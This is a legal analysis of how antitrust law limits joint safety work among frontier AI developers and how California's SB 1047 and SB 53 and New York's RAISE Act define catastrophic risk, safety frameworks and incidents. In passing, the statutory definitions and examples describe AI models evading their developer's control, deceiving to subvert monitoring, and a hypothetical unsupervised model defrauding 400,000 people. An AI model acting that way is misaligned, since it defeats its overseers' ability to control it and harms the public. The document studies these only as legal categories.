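# Definitions of catastrophic risk and safety protocols in frontier AI laws, and their use in setting antitrust limits on joint safety work

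## Antitrust law and joint safety work among AI developers

Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, limits the agreements that rival companies may make. Its best-known targets are cartels, in which sellers fix a price, divide up customers or agree to produce less. The law also covers other agreements between competitors, including those meant to keep a dangerous product from hurting people. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other developers of the most capable AI models are competitors, and some of them work together on the dangers of their models.

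Lawmakers have been specifying which AI dangers a developer must manage. California's SB 1047 (which the governor vetoed in 2024), its successor SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act each define large-scale harm from AI. None of the four is an antitrust measure, but such a definition might help an enforcer, a court or Congress tell real safety work from a cartel that invokes safety. Whether it could do so depends on what antitrust law already permits and how the definition would be used in antitrust law.

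Joint safety work here means research, testing, information sharing or agreements between competing AI developers to reduce risks from AI models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists seven kinds. Developers can test one another's models, share reports of accidents and near misses, exchange safety methods and measurements, pool computing power for safety tests, build models together for use in testing, write common technical standards, and agree to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Some of this work is already under way. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own tests on the other's public models, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, exchange safety information under a voluntary arrangement. Most of the legal difficulty concerns the pause, which, unlike the other six kinds, holds something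 back from the market instead of adding something such as knowledge or computing power.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which makes every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" illegal. The offense requires an agreement, so a developer that decides alone to hold back a model does not violate Section 1, but two developers that promise each other to hold back their models may well violate it.

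Read literally, Section 1 of the Sherman Act would outlaw ordinary business, since every contract restrains somebody. Courts therefore condemn only unreasonable restraints, which they identify using two main tests. Under the per se rule, they condemn price-fixing, market division and, ordinarily, output restraints (agreements between competitors to produce, release or develop less) without examining their effects. Defendants cannot justify such an agreement by showing that it did some good. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, where the court weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court described this as a three-step process. The plaintiff must show substantial harm to competition in some market, the defendant may respond by showing a competitive benefit, and the plaintiff may then show that a less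 restrictive arrangement would have produced the same benefit. Courts also use a shorter version, the "quick look", for arrangements whose harm would be obvious to anyone with a basic understanding of economics.

The choice of test often settles the case, so lawyers fight hard over it, and the label "output restraint" does not always end the argument. Felstead points to *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a college sports association's limits on televised football. Sports teams have to agree on some rules or there is no game to sell. Courts may also hold off from the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. Developers defending a coordinated pause could make the second argument with some force, because no court has a body of cases on AI pauses. The first looks harder for them. A developer can plainly release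 a model without its rivals' consent. (The association lost its case anyway, under the gentler test.)

Courts can also apply the rule of reason to ancillary restraints, which are limits that serve a larger legitimate transaction. In the classic example, an English case of 1711, the seller of a bakery promised not to compete with the buyer for a limited time and in a limited area. The promise reduced competition, but it made the bakery worth buying. A confidentiality clause in a joint testing agreement fits this pattern well, but a clause on when each developer may release its next model fits badly unless the testing could not happen without it.

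The Justice Department can bring civil and criminal antitrust cases, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones, and state attorneys general can sue under federal law or their own states' antitrust statutes. Private parties bring most of the suits. Under Section 4 of the Clayton Act, a person whose business or property is injured by an antitrust violation can recover three times the damage (treble damages), plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee, so even a small chance of losing is expensive. In September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions brought such a suit, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class, over an alleged agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google to slow development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to the companies agreeing to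 slow down, but not to each company slowing down by its own choice, which is the distinction Section 1 draws.

### Why public safety is a weak defense

If an agreement between AI developers restrains competition but makes a disaster less likely, American courts will mostly refuse to weigh the safety benefit against the restraint. The leading authority is the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's 69,000 members included about 12,000 consulting engineers, who worked on projects such as bridges, airports and factories. Its code of ethics forbade competitive bidding, so a client had to choose an engineer on background and reputation before the two could discuss a fee. When the government sued in 1972, the society argued that bidding would tempt engineers to do cheap, inferior work that would endanger the public.

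The trial court made no finding on whether bidding had ever led to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court held that no finding was necessary, because the society's argument would have failed even if true. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, reasoned that under the rule of reason, courts consider only a restraint's effect on competition, not every reasonable argument for it. He called the society's plea "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already judged that competition tends to improve every element of a bargain, including safety and durability, and a defendant cannot ask a court to reopen that judgment for one trade.

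He also saw no way to limit an exception for dangerous products. Cars, drugs, foods and aircraft parts can all kill people if they are badly made, so the exception would nearly repeal the statute. People who believe their industry is special should take the argument to Congress, which has granted exemptions to farm cooperatives, insurers and newspapers, among others.

In a footnote to *Professional Engineers*, the Court gave no weight to the society's reliance on the Brooks Act, a federal statute under which the government chose its own engineers by much the same method that the society wanted to impose on all buyers. The Court reasoned that the Act did not purport to exempt engineers from antitrust law, and that one buyer's reasonable choice did not entitle sellers to force it on every other buyer. The parallel to AI is imperfect, but this reasoning makes it harder to argue that a legislature's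 concern about a danger will by itself excuse an agreement between competitors to reduce it.

The decision leaves room for some restraints. In another footnote, the Court accepted that sellers may adopt marketing restraints for product safety if the restraints have no anticompetitive effect and are reasonably ancillary to protecting the public or avoiding liability. The majority also thought that ethical norms could sometimes regulate and promote competition, and the lower court had left the society free to propose a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, agreed that the ban was unlawful because it was far too broad, but would have left open whether benefits other than competition could ever help justify a profession's rules. Five justices joined the stricter reasoning, though, and a developer would face that reasoning in court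 today.

The better argument for joint safety work is therefore usually that an arrangement does not suppress competition, or that it improves competition. Two developers that share a method for detecting dangerous behavior can each sell a more reliable product, and they still compete on everything else. A defender of a coordinated pause has to argue instead that competition on speed is itself dangerous. That may be true, but it is very nearly the argument the engineers made about competition on price.

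### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) gives research partners some antitrust protection. Congress first passed it in 1984 as the National Cooperative Research Act, out of concern that the threat of litigation was holding back American technology, and extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004.

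Under the act, a person's conduct in making or performing a contract for a joint venture "shall not be deemed illegal per se" (OpenJurist, *15 USC 4302*). A court must judge whether the conduct is reasonable, considering its effects in properly defined markets, including markets for research and development. The same rule applies to standards organizations while they develop standards. Participants in a joint venture can also limit their liability to actual rather than treble damages if they notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement and stay within what they disclosed. A defendant that wins may recover its legal fees if the claim was frivolous or in bad faith. These protections do not make a venture lawful, and a plaintiff can still sue and win.

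Whether a safety collaboration qualifies depends on the statutory meaning of "joint venture", which is broad for research. It covers theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing, and the collection and exchange of research information. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that a well-drafted AI safety collaboration could qualify. That seems right for joint testing or a shared set of safety experiments.

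The act does not protect venturers when they exchange information about costs, prices, sales, marketing or production that the venture does not reasonably require, or when they use the venture to divide markets. With narrow exceptions, it also excludes agreements that restrict what the parties market or produce outside the venture, and agreements that restrict their other research and development, unless the venturers reasonably need such a limit to protect proprietary information or the venture's results. A coordinated pause falls almost squarely within these last exclusions, because it consists entirely of limits on what each developer builds and releases for itself. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the act to cover output restraints that demonstrably reduce risk, under a transparent and time-limited process. Under the current act, such a restraint is left to ordinary antitrust law,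 where the per se rule may well apply.

### Article 101 and the European block exemption

European Union law starts with a similar prohibition but then takes a different approach. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements to limit or control production, markets, technical development or investment. An agreement to pause AI development would closely fit the example of limiting technical development. Article 101(2) makes prohibited agreements void.

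Article 101(3) exempts an agreement from the prohibition if it meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress; it must give consumers a fair share of the benefit; its restrictions must be indispensable to achieving that benefit; and it must not let the parties eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question. The companies must prove all four. This wording leaves more room for a safety argument than the American rule of reason does, because "technical progress" doesn't have to mean more competition, though how much more room is hard to say. Fewer accidents might count as progress, but a developer would still have to show that the benefit reaches consumers and that no milder restriction would achieve it.

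The European Commission can issue block exemptions, regulations that declare a whole class of agreements to satisfy Article 101(3), so that companies need not argue the four conditions each time. Regulation 2023/1066 does this for research and development. If the partners compete with each other, their combined share of the relevant markets must not exceed 25 percent when they sign. All partners must have full access to the final results for further research and for use. The whole agreement loses its exemption if it contains any of the regulation's "hardcore" restrictions. These include price-fixing, limits on output (with some exceptions for joint production and sales), and restrictions on a partner's independent research in unrelated fields, or in the same field after the joint work ends.

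A joint safety test between two developers might qualify, although it is unclear which market a safety test belongs to, and the leading developers could easily exceed 25 percent of whichever market a court chose. The regulation's recitals, which Felstead quotes, list the benefits of joint research to consumers as new or improved products, quicker launches and lower prices, whereas a pause would delay launches. There is also little sign that EU officials favor a pause. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that in September 2026 the EU's top antitrust enforcer presented competition between AI developers as something that reduces risk.

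### The missing American guidelines

For almost 25 years, American companies could consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000 to explain how they would analyze joint projects. The guidelines set out two "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would ordinarily leave alone. The first covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of each affected market. The second covered joint research where at least three other independent research efforts had the assets and the incentive to pursue a close substitute. Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal per se. A project that included every leading AI developer would probably have fallen outside both zones, while a project between two of them might have qualified for the second.

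The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying that they relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected the case law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, dissented. The withdrawal left companies to interpret the statutes and cases themselves. American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, observed in its comment to the agencies, *Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026), that many firms lack the expertise to do so. The agencies had earlier withdrawn their health care policy statements, which lawyers in many other industries had used as a guide to legally safe exchanges of information.

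With Ferguson as chair, the agencies changed direction and opened a public inquiry into replacement guidance on February 23, 2026. In its announcement, the Justice Department invited comment on which topics needed guidance, such as joint licensing and conditional dealing with competitors; which new technologies and business models needed it, such as algorithmic pricing, data sharing and labor collaborations; and which legal, economic or technological developments a revision should consider. AI safety was not among the examples. The agencies later extended the comment deadline from April 24 to May 21.

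Some of the answers still bear on joint safety work. The American Action Forum suggested that exchanges of non-economic data are unlikely to raise competitive concerns. It also expected AI developers to need industry-wide standards for model testing, and favored judging those standards under the rule of reason. If the agencies adopted the first suggestion, it would cover most accident reports and most test results. Several of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) polled in July wanted the safe harbors back because clients like bright-line rules.

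As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have issued new guidelines. In September, a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether the collaborations were a problem, Law360 reported. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) showed a continuing debate over whether existing law was enough or the agencies should give clearer guidance. A developer that wants an answer sooner can ask the Justice Department for a business review, a statement of how the department views one specific proposal. Requesting a review takes work and requires the developer to show the department its plan first.

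### Three uses of a definition

A definition from an AI safety statute might now be brought into antitrust law. If two developers want to exchange test results on whether their models could help a person make a biological weapon, and the definition covers that danger, its effect on them depends entirely on where in that law it is placed.

A definition could mark the limit of an exemption, a statutory provision that takes defined conduct outside antitrust liability. Congress wrote one in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which allowed companies to exchange "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" for a cybersecurity purpose without violating the antitrust laws. Those defined terms determined what information the exemption covered. If Congress exempted the exchange of test results about a defined AI danger, the two developers would defeat a government or private antitrust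 suit by showing that their exchange fell within the definition. A federal antitrust bill introduced in 2026 takes this general approach, with its own definitions. The drawback is that each word of a definition can be litigated. Courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly, so a vague phrase tends to hurt the company that relies on it, while an overly broad one removes protection from customers who had no say in the exemption.

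A safe harbor is weaker than an exemption because it only defines a zone of conduct that enforcers say they will not normally challenge. The Justice Department and the FTC could create one without Congress by stating in new guidelines that they do not expect to challenge exchanges of test results about the defined danger. Conduct would not be unlawful merely because it fell outside the zone, so a rough definition would do less damage than in an exemption, and the agencies could revise it as models change. But a safe harbor need not bind courts, private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and the agencies can withdraw it, as they did in 2024. The subscribers who sued in September 2026 could have brought the same case even if the old guidelines had still been in force.

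The definition might also serve as evidence of purpose in a case under the rule of reason, which would require no new statute or guidelines. Courts applying the rule consider why the parties adopted a restraint. Justice Louis Brandeis explained in *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918) that good intentions will not save a bad restraint, but knowing the intent helps a court interpret the facts and predict the consequences. Our two developers could point to the statute to show that legislators took the danger seriously and that the developers had an ordinary reason to compare results. That makes it less plausible that the exchange was a cover for something else. They still could not argue that safety outweighs a loss of competition, because *Professional Engineers* rules out that argument. And if the exchange also included planned release dates or prices, the definition would make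 that material look worse, because nobody needs it to judge whether a model can help build a weapon.

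## How California and New York define catastrophic risk and safety protocols

A legislature, agency or court could borrow a definition of catastrophic AI risk from any of four California and New York texts. The California Legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 and, after the governor vetoed it, enacted the narrower SB 53 in September 2025. New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and a second version replaced it in March 2026. Each text covers the largest AI models, defines a kind of disaster, and requires developers to write down how they will avoid it and to report certain incidents. The definitions differ enough that the same crime wave could meet two of them but probably not the other two.

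### Critical harm in SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to "covered models". The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined these as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model on more data, would have created a new covered model only if the original was a covered model and the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill also applied to "covered model derivatives", such as unmodified copies and copies combined with other software.

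The disaster to avoid was "critical harm", meaning any of four outcomes that a covered model or a derivative "caused or materially enabled":

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model either carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
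- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill's definitions did not say how many casualties counted as "mass casualties", and the last item is a catch-all, so a developer would have been unsure exactly which harms were covered. The term did not cover harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, harm from the model combined with other software if the model made no material contribution, or harm with no real connection to the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model.

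The bill required developers to adopt a written safety and security protocol before they started training a covered model. The protocol had to set out protections that would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care, in terms objective enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. It had to include a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, explain how the tests dealt with later modifications, and state when the developer would carry out a full shutdown. The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm.

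An "artificial intelligence safety incident" was an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt, in one of four ways: the model acted without a user's request; its weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it responds) escaped, leaked or were obtained without authorization; important technical or administrative controls failed; or someone used the model without authorization to cause or enable critical harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident to the attorney general.

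Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). His veto message, reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), focused more on which models the bill covered than on how it defined critical harm. He thought that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

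### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) replaces critical harm with "catastrophic risk". This is a "foreseeable and material risk" of a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if a frontier developer would "materially contribute" to the disaster by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things listed in the bill.

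A catastrophic risk is the possibility of a harmful outcome, whereas "critical harm" in SB 1047 was the outcome itself, so a developer can have a catastrophic risk for years without any harm occurring. The law doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "foreseeable and material". Under SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" wording, a developer could have argued that a danger was worth accepting, but a risk can be foreseeable and material even if it is reasonable to take.

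"Materially contribute" is a modest causal test because the developer need not be the only cause of the disaster, or even the main one. Storage also counts, so a company that secures its model weights poorly and has them stolen may have contributed to what the thief does with them.

Deaths and serious injuries are counted together, so 30 people killed and 21 seriously injured would meet the threshold. The committee's synopsis shortens this to more than 50 deaths, which makes the threshold sound higher than it is. Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. It is less clear whether lost business counts. A cyberattack that stopped a thousand factories for a week without breaking or erasing anything might cost far more than $1 billion, but a lawyer could argue that no property was damaged or lost.

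The single-incident requirement seems to apply to casualties as well as monetary losses, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reads it that way.

A model can pose a catastrophic risk by providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Two developers that compare how well their models could guide a novice through making a pathogen are working directly on this risk. A model can also pose a catastrophic risk by evading the control of its developer or user, which need not involve any crime.

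The remaining route is conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Grammatically, the oversight condition applies to the cyberattack as well as the crimes. A hacker who directs a model step by step while it breaks into a power company is supervising it, so that attack probably falls outside this route however much damage it does. SB 1047 would have covered it. This is a large gap for anyone who hopes to use SB 53 to define safety work, because tests of how much a model can help a human attacker are an obvious thing for developers to compare.

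SB 53 also has three exclusions, covering risks from:

- information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data);
- lawful activity of the federal government;
- a combination of the frontier model with other software, if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm.

SB 53's exclusion for public information is narrower than SB 1047's in one respect. Under SB 1047, a developer could point to any source that was not itself a covered model or a derivative of one, apparently including a smaller chatbot. A developer cannot point to a foundation model under SB 53, and smaller chatbots are usually foundation models too.

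SB 53 contains two definitions of catastrophic risk. The one above is in California's Business and Professions Code. The act also added whistleblower protections to the Labor Code, where the definition refers to foundation models in general instead of frontier models. The act can therefore protect a safety employee at a frontier developer who reports a danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company's published framework does not have to cover that model. The Labor Code's list of incidents is also slightly wider, because it includes a theft of model weights that leads only to property loss. Another law that adopted "catastrophic risk" from SB 53 would have to specify which definition applies.

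### Critical safety incidents and the frontier AI framework

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under the main definition, four kinds of event qualify:

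- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized modification or removal of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

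Stolen weights and loss of control therefore count as critical safety incidents only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts even if nobody is injured, because such a risk can materialize as property damage alone. Deception can count without any harm or injury. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model but had not yet used them, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident. The term would therefore be of little help to developers that want to exchange reports of near misses.

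Large frontier developers, whose annual revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The law defines this as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices;
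2. setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
4. reviewing assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures;
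7. securing unreleased weights;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing the company so that these processes actually happen;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, including models that get around oversight.

None of the ten items sets a safety standard. A developer with a lax framework complies as long as the framework covers the list and the developer publishes and follows it. The list is still relevant to joint work, because an industry can hardly have "consensus" best practices unless its members compare what they do, and one developer's tests of another's model could serve as a third-party assessment. The definition of "deploy" also helps a little, because it excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation. Two companies can therefore exchange unreleased models for testing without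 first publishing the transparency report that SB 53 requires for a deployment.

### How the California wording changed

The California wording changed a good deal in committee. In June 2024, the bill covered damage from infrastructure cyberattacks "either in a single incident or over multiple related incidents", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The enrolled version shortened this to "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks".

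An earlier version of SB 53 was closer to the bill's predecessor than the final version was. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a July 16 hearing, describes a version in which catastrophic risk meant harm to more than 100 people or more than $1 billion in damage, arising from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" that involved a "dangerous capability". The bill defined dangerous capability separately to cover expert-level assistance with the same four kinds of weapon; conducting or assisting in a cyberattack; committing extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony with limited human intervention; and evading control.

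By the hearing on September 11, legislators had moved dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk and narrowed them. They removed assistance with a cyberattack and the words "scheme, or course of conduct", changed "limited" human intervention to no meaningful human oversight, and replaced the open class of serious or violent felonies with murder and assault. They also narrowed the definition of incidents, which in July had included theft of model weights that injured no one, deception without proof of increased risk, and loss of control that damaged only property. The safety and security protocol, which in July had to go into "specific detail", became the frontier AI framework.

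According to the committee's September analysis, the narrowing was meant to address the concerns of the bill's opponents. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, and three other business groups opposed it unless amended, while Anthropic supported it. The same round of changes raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and added the exclusions for public information, federal activity and share values. One change instead broadened the bill by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50.

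The general shape of the definition had a more principled basis. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley to advise on regulating frontier models. Their June 2025 report urged lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that AI models add to what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The committee defended the three routes on that basis. A search engine might point someone toward the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model could pull the information together and guide the person through making one. The committee's analysis also discusses deepfakes, manipulation, bias and lost jobs, but these count as catastrophic risks only if they lead to mass injury or huge property loss by a listed route.

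This history should make antitrust lawyers cautious about using the definition in their own field. Legislators were negotiating over a definition that imposes duties, which companies generally want to keep narrow. Nobody in Sacramento was bargaining for the broad definition a company would want if it sought antitrust protection under the same words.

### New York's two versions

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), after legislators agreed to amend it in 2026.

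The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that both houses had passed, resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property, caused or materially enabled by a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. The harm did not have to come from a single incident, but it had to result from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model's conduct that involved no meaningful human intervention and would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human committed it.

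The 2025 text also covered cases in which a person does the final damage, which the other three do not address separately. The harm counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

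A large developer needed a safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to describe reasonable protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm", cybersecurity good enough to reduce the risk from sophisticated attackers, and a detailed testing procedure. It also had to name senior staff responsible for compliance. The developer could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Safety incidents included stolen weights, failed controls and unrequested autonomous behavior if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if it caused no injury.

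Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It repeals the article containing these provisions and enacts a new one. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces critical harm with catastrophic risk, and the safety and security protocol with a frontier AI framework. It also covers critical safety incidents like those in California's law, and removes the ban on deploying a model when doing so would create an unreasonable risk.

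Law firms describe New York's new definition slightly differently. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats catastrophic risk as the same in both states, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* describes the definition as a copy of California's. But the summary in Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) includes loss of control only if the model evades control "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

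The statutory texts support Morrison Foerster and Cooley. New York's definition matches the one in California's Business and Professions Code word for word, apart from the numbering of paragraphs and the spelling out of "fifty" and "one billion". The condition that Wiley reports is in the New York bill, but as part of the deception category of critical safety incident, as in California. Including it in the definition of catastrophic risk would make that definition circular. However, Cooley also attributes an annual audit and protections for employees to the original RAISE Act, and the version that both houses passed contains neither.

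The two states' other requirements still differ. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten matters, while a California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" them. New York allows 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days, exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, and covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. New York also defines "person" to include a joint venture and a "group of persons acting in concert", as SB 1047 did, whereas SB 53 does not define the word. If rival developers together trained a large model for use in safety tests, New York could therefore treat their venture as a frontier developer in its own right.

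### A model that grows past the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and improves it by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with another 2.5 × 10^25. The total is 9.5 × 10^25, just short of the threshold of 10^26. Six months later the developer trains the model with another 0.8 × 10^25 operations, which brings the total to 1.03 × 10^26.

Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the newest version is a frontier model because both laws add the computing power used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The term "frontier developer" includes anyone who has started training a model and "intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, so if the company planned all three stages from the start, it became a frontier developer on the first day of training.

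The older texts would probably not have covered this model. SB 1047 applied its fine-tuning rule only to models that were already covered, and this one was not. The 2025 RAISE Act also required a computing cost of more than $100 million, and counted only the cost of "the final training run". At an assumed price of $1 million per 10^24 operations, the three stages cost $70 million, $25 million and $8 million, so only their total exceeds $100 million. The EU AI Act's compute threshold is ten times lower, and the first stage alone would have exceeded it.

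The newer wording is unclear when two companies train the same model. If a second company downloads the model at 9.5 × 10^25 operations and does the last 0.8 × 10^25 itself, the result appears to be a frontier model, since the count includes the original run. But a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, at least the threshold amount of computing power to train the model. The second company has used less than a tenth of that amount, so on the more natural reading it is not a frontier developer. Catastrophic risk has to come from a frontier developer's activities, so this model could be as dangerous as any other of its size and still pose no catastrophic risk in the legal sense. This reading is open to argument, and Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

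### Small frauds that add up

Suppose next that a criminal sets a frontier model to commit fraud and leaves it unsupervised. Over four months, the model deceives 400,000 people into sending an average of $3,000 each, for a total of $1.2 billion. This is theft by false pretense with no meaningful human oversight, and the loss exceeds the $1 billion threshold. But it is a catastrophe under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act only if the 400,000 frauds count as a "single incident".

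The frauds could fairly be counted as a single incident. They share a cause, a method and a model, and the statute refers to a model's "conduct", which can go on for some time. Most people would call a computer worm that damaged 400,000 machines one incident. The California Legislature also directed that SB 53 be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", an instruction that New York's amendment lacks.

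The drafting history supports the narrow reading and probably outweighs this argument. In July 2025 the California bill covered a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident, and a four-month fraud is clearly a scheme. Legislators removed those words, so a court that read "single incident" to include the whole campaign would in effect be restoring them. New York's history is similar, since the 2025 act had no single-incident requirement and the amendment added one. Under the narrow reading, the developer would not even have to report the campaign as a critical safety incident, because nobody was physically hurt and no catastrophic risk had materialized. If the model had instead stolen $1.2 billion from one bank in an afternoon, the theft would clearly be a single incident.

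SB 1047 would easily have covered the 400,000 frauds, because its threshold was $500 million and it did not limit the harm to one incident. The 2025 RAISE Act probably would have too, although the developer could have argued that the criminal was an intervening human actor whose conduct it could not have foreseen.

### No definition of safety

None of the four texts defines "safety" or "safety research". Of the twelve terms in SB 53's main definitions section, only "critical safety incident" contains the word "safety". SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE Act defined a safety incident and a safety and security protocol, but not safety itself. The amended RAISE Act lets a new state office consider further reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency", and both words take their ordinary meaning.

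The lack of a definition of safety work does little harm in disclosure laws, where developers need to know what to document and when to notify the authorities. An antitrust rule for joint safety work would have to describe an activity, but these laws define dangers, documents and events. They come closest to describing safety work when they state the purpose of the frontier AI framework, which is to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. A drafter could build on those three verbs, but "mitigate" could cover anything from sharing a software filter to agreeing not to release a model.

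### The four texts compared

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million; some fine-tuned versions and derivatives | Foundation models above 10^26 operations, later training included | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million; some smaller models trained from a frontier model | Same as SB 53 |
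| Defined danger | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| People killed or injured | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | Same as SB 53 |
| Financial threshold | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
| Single incident required | No | Yes | No | Yes |
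| Human-directed cyberattack | Covered, if on critical infrastructure | Probably not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
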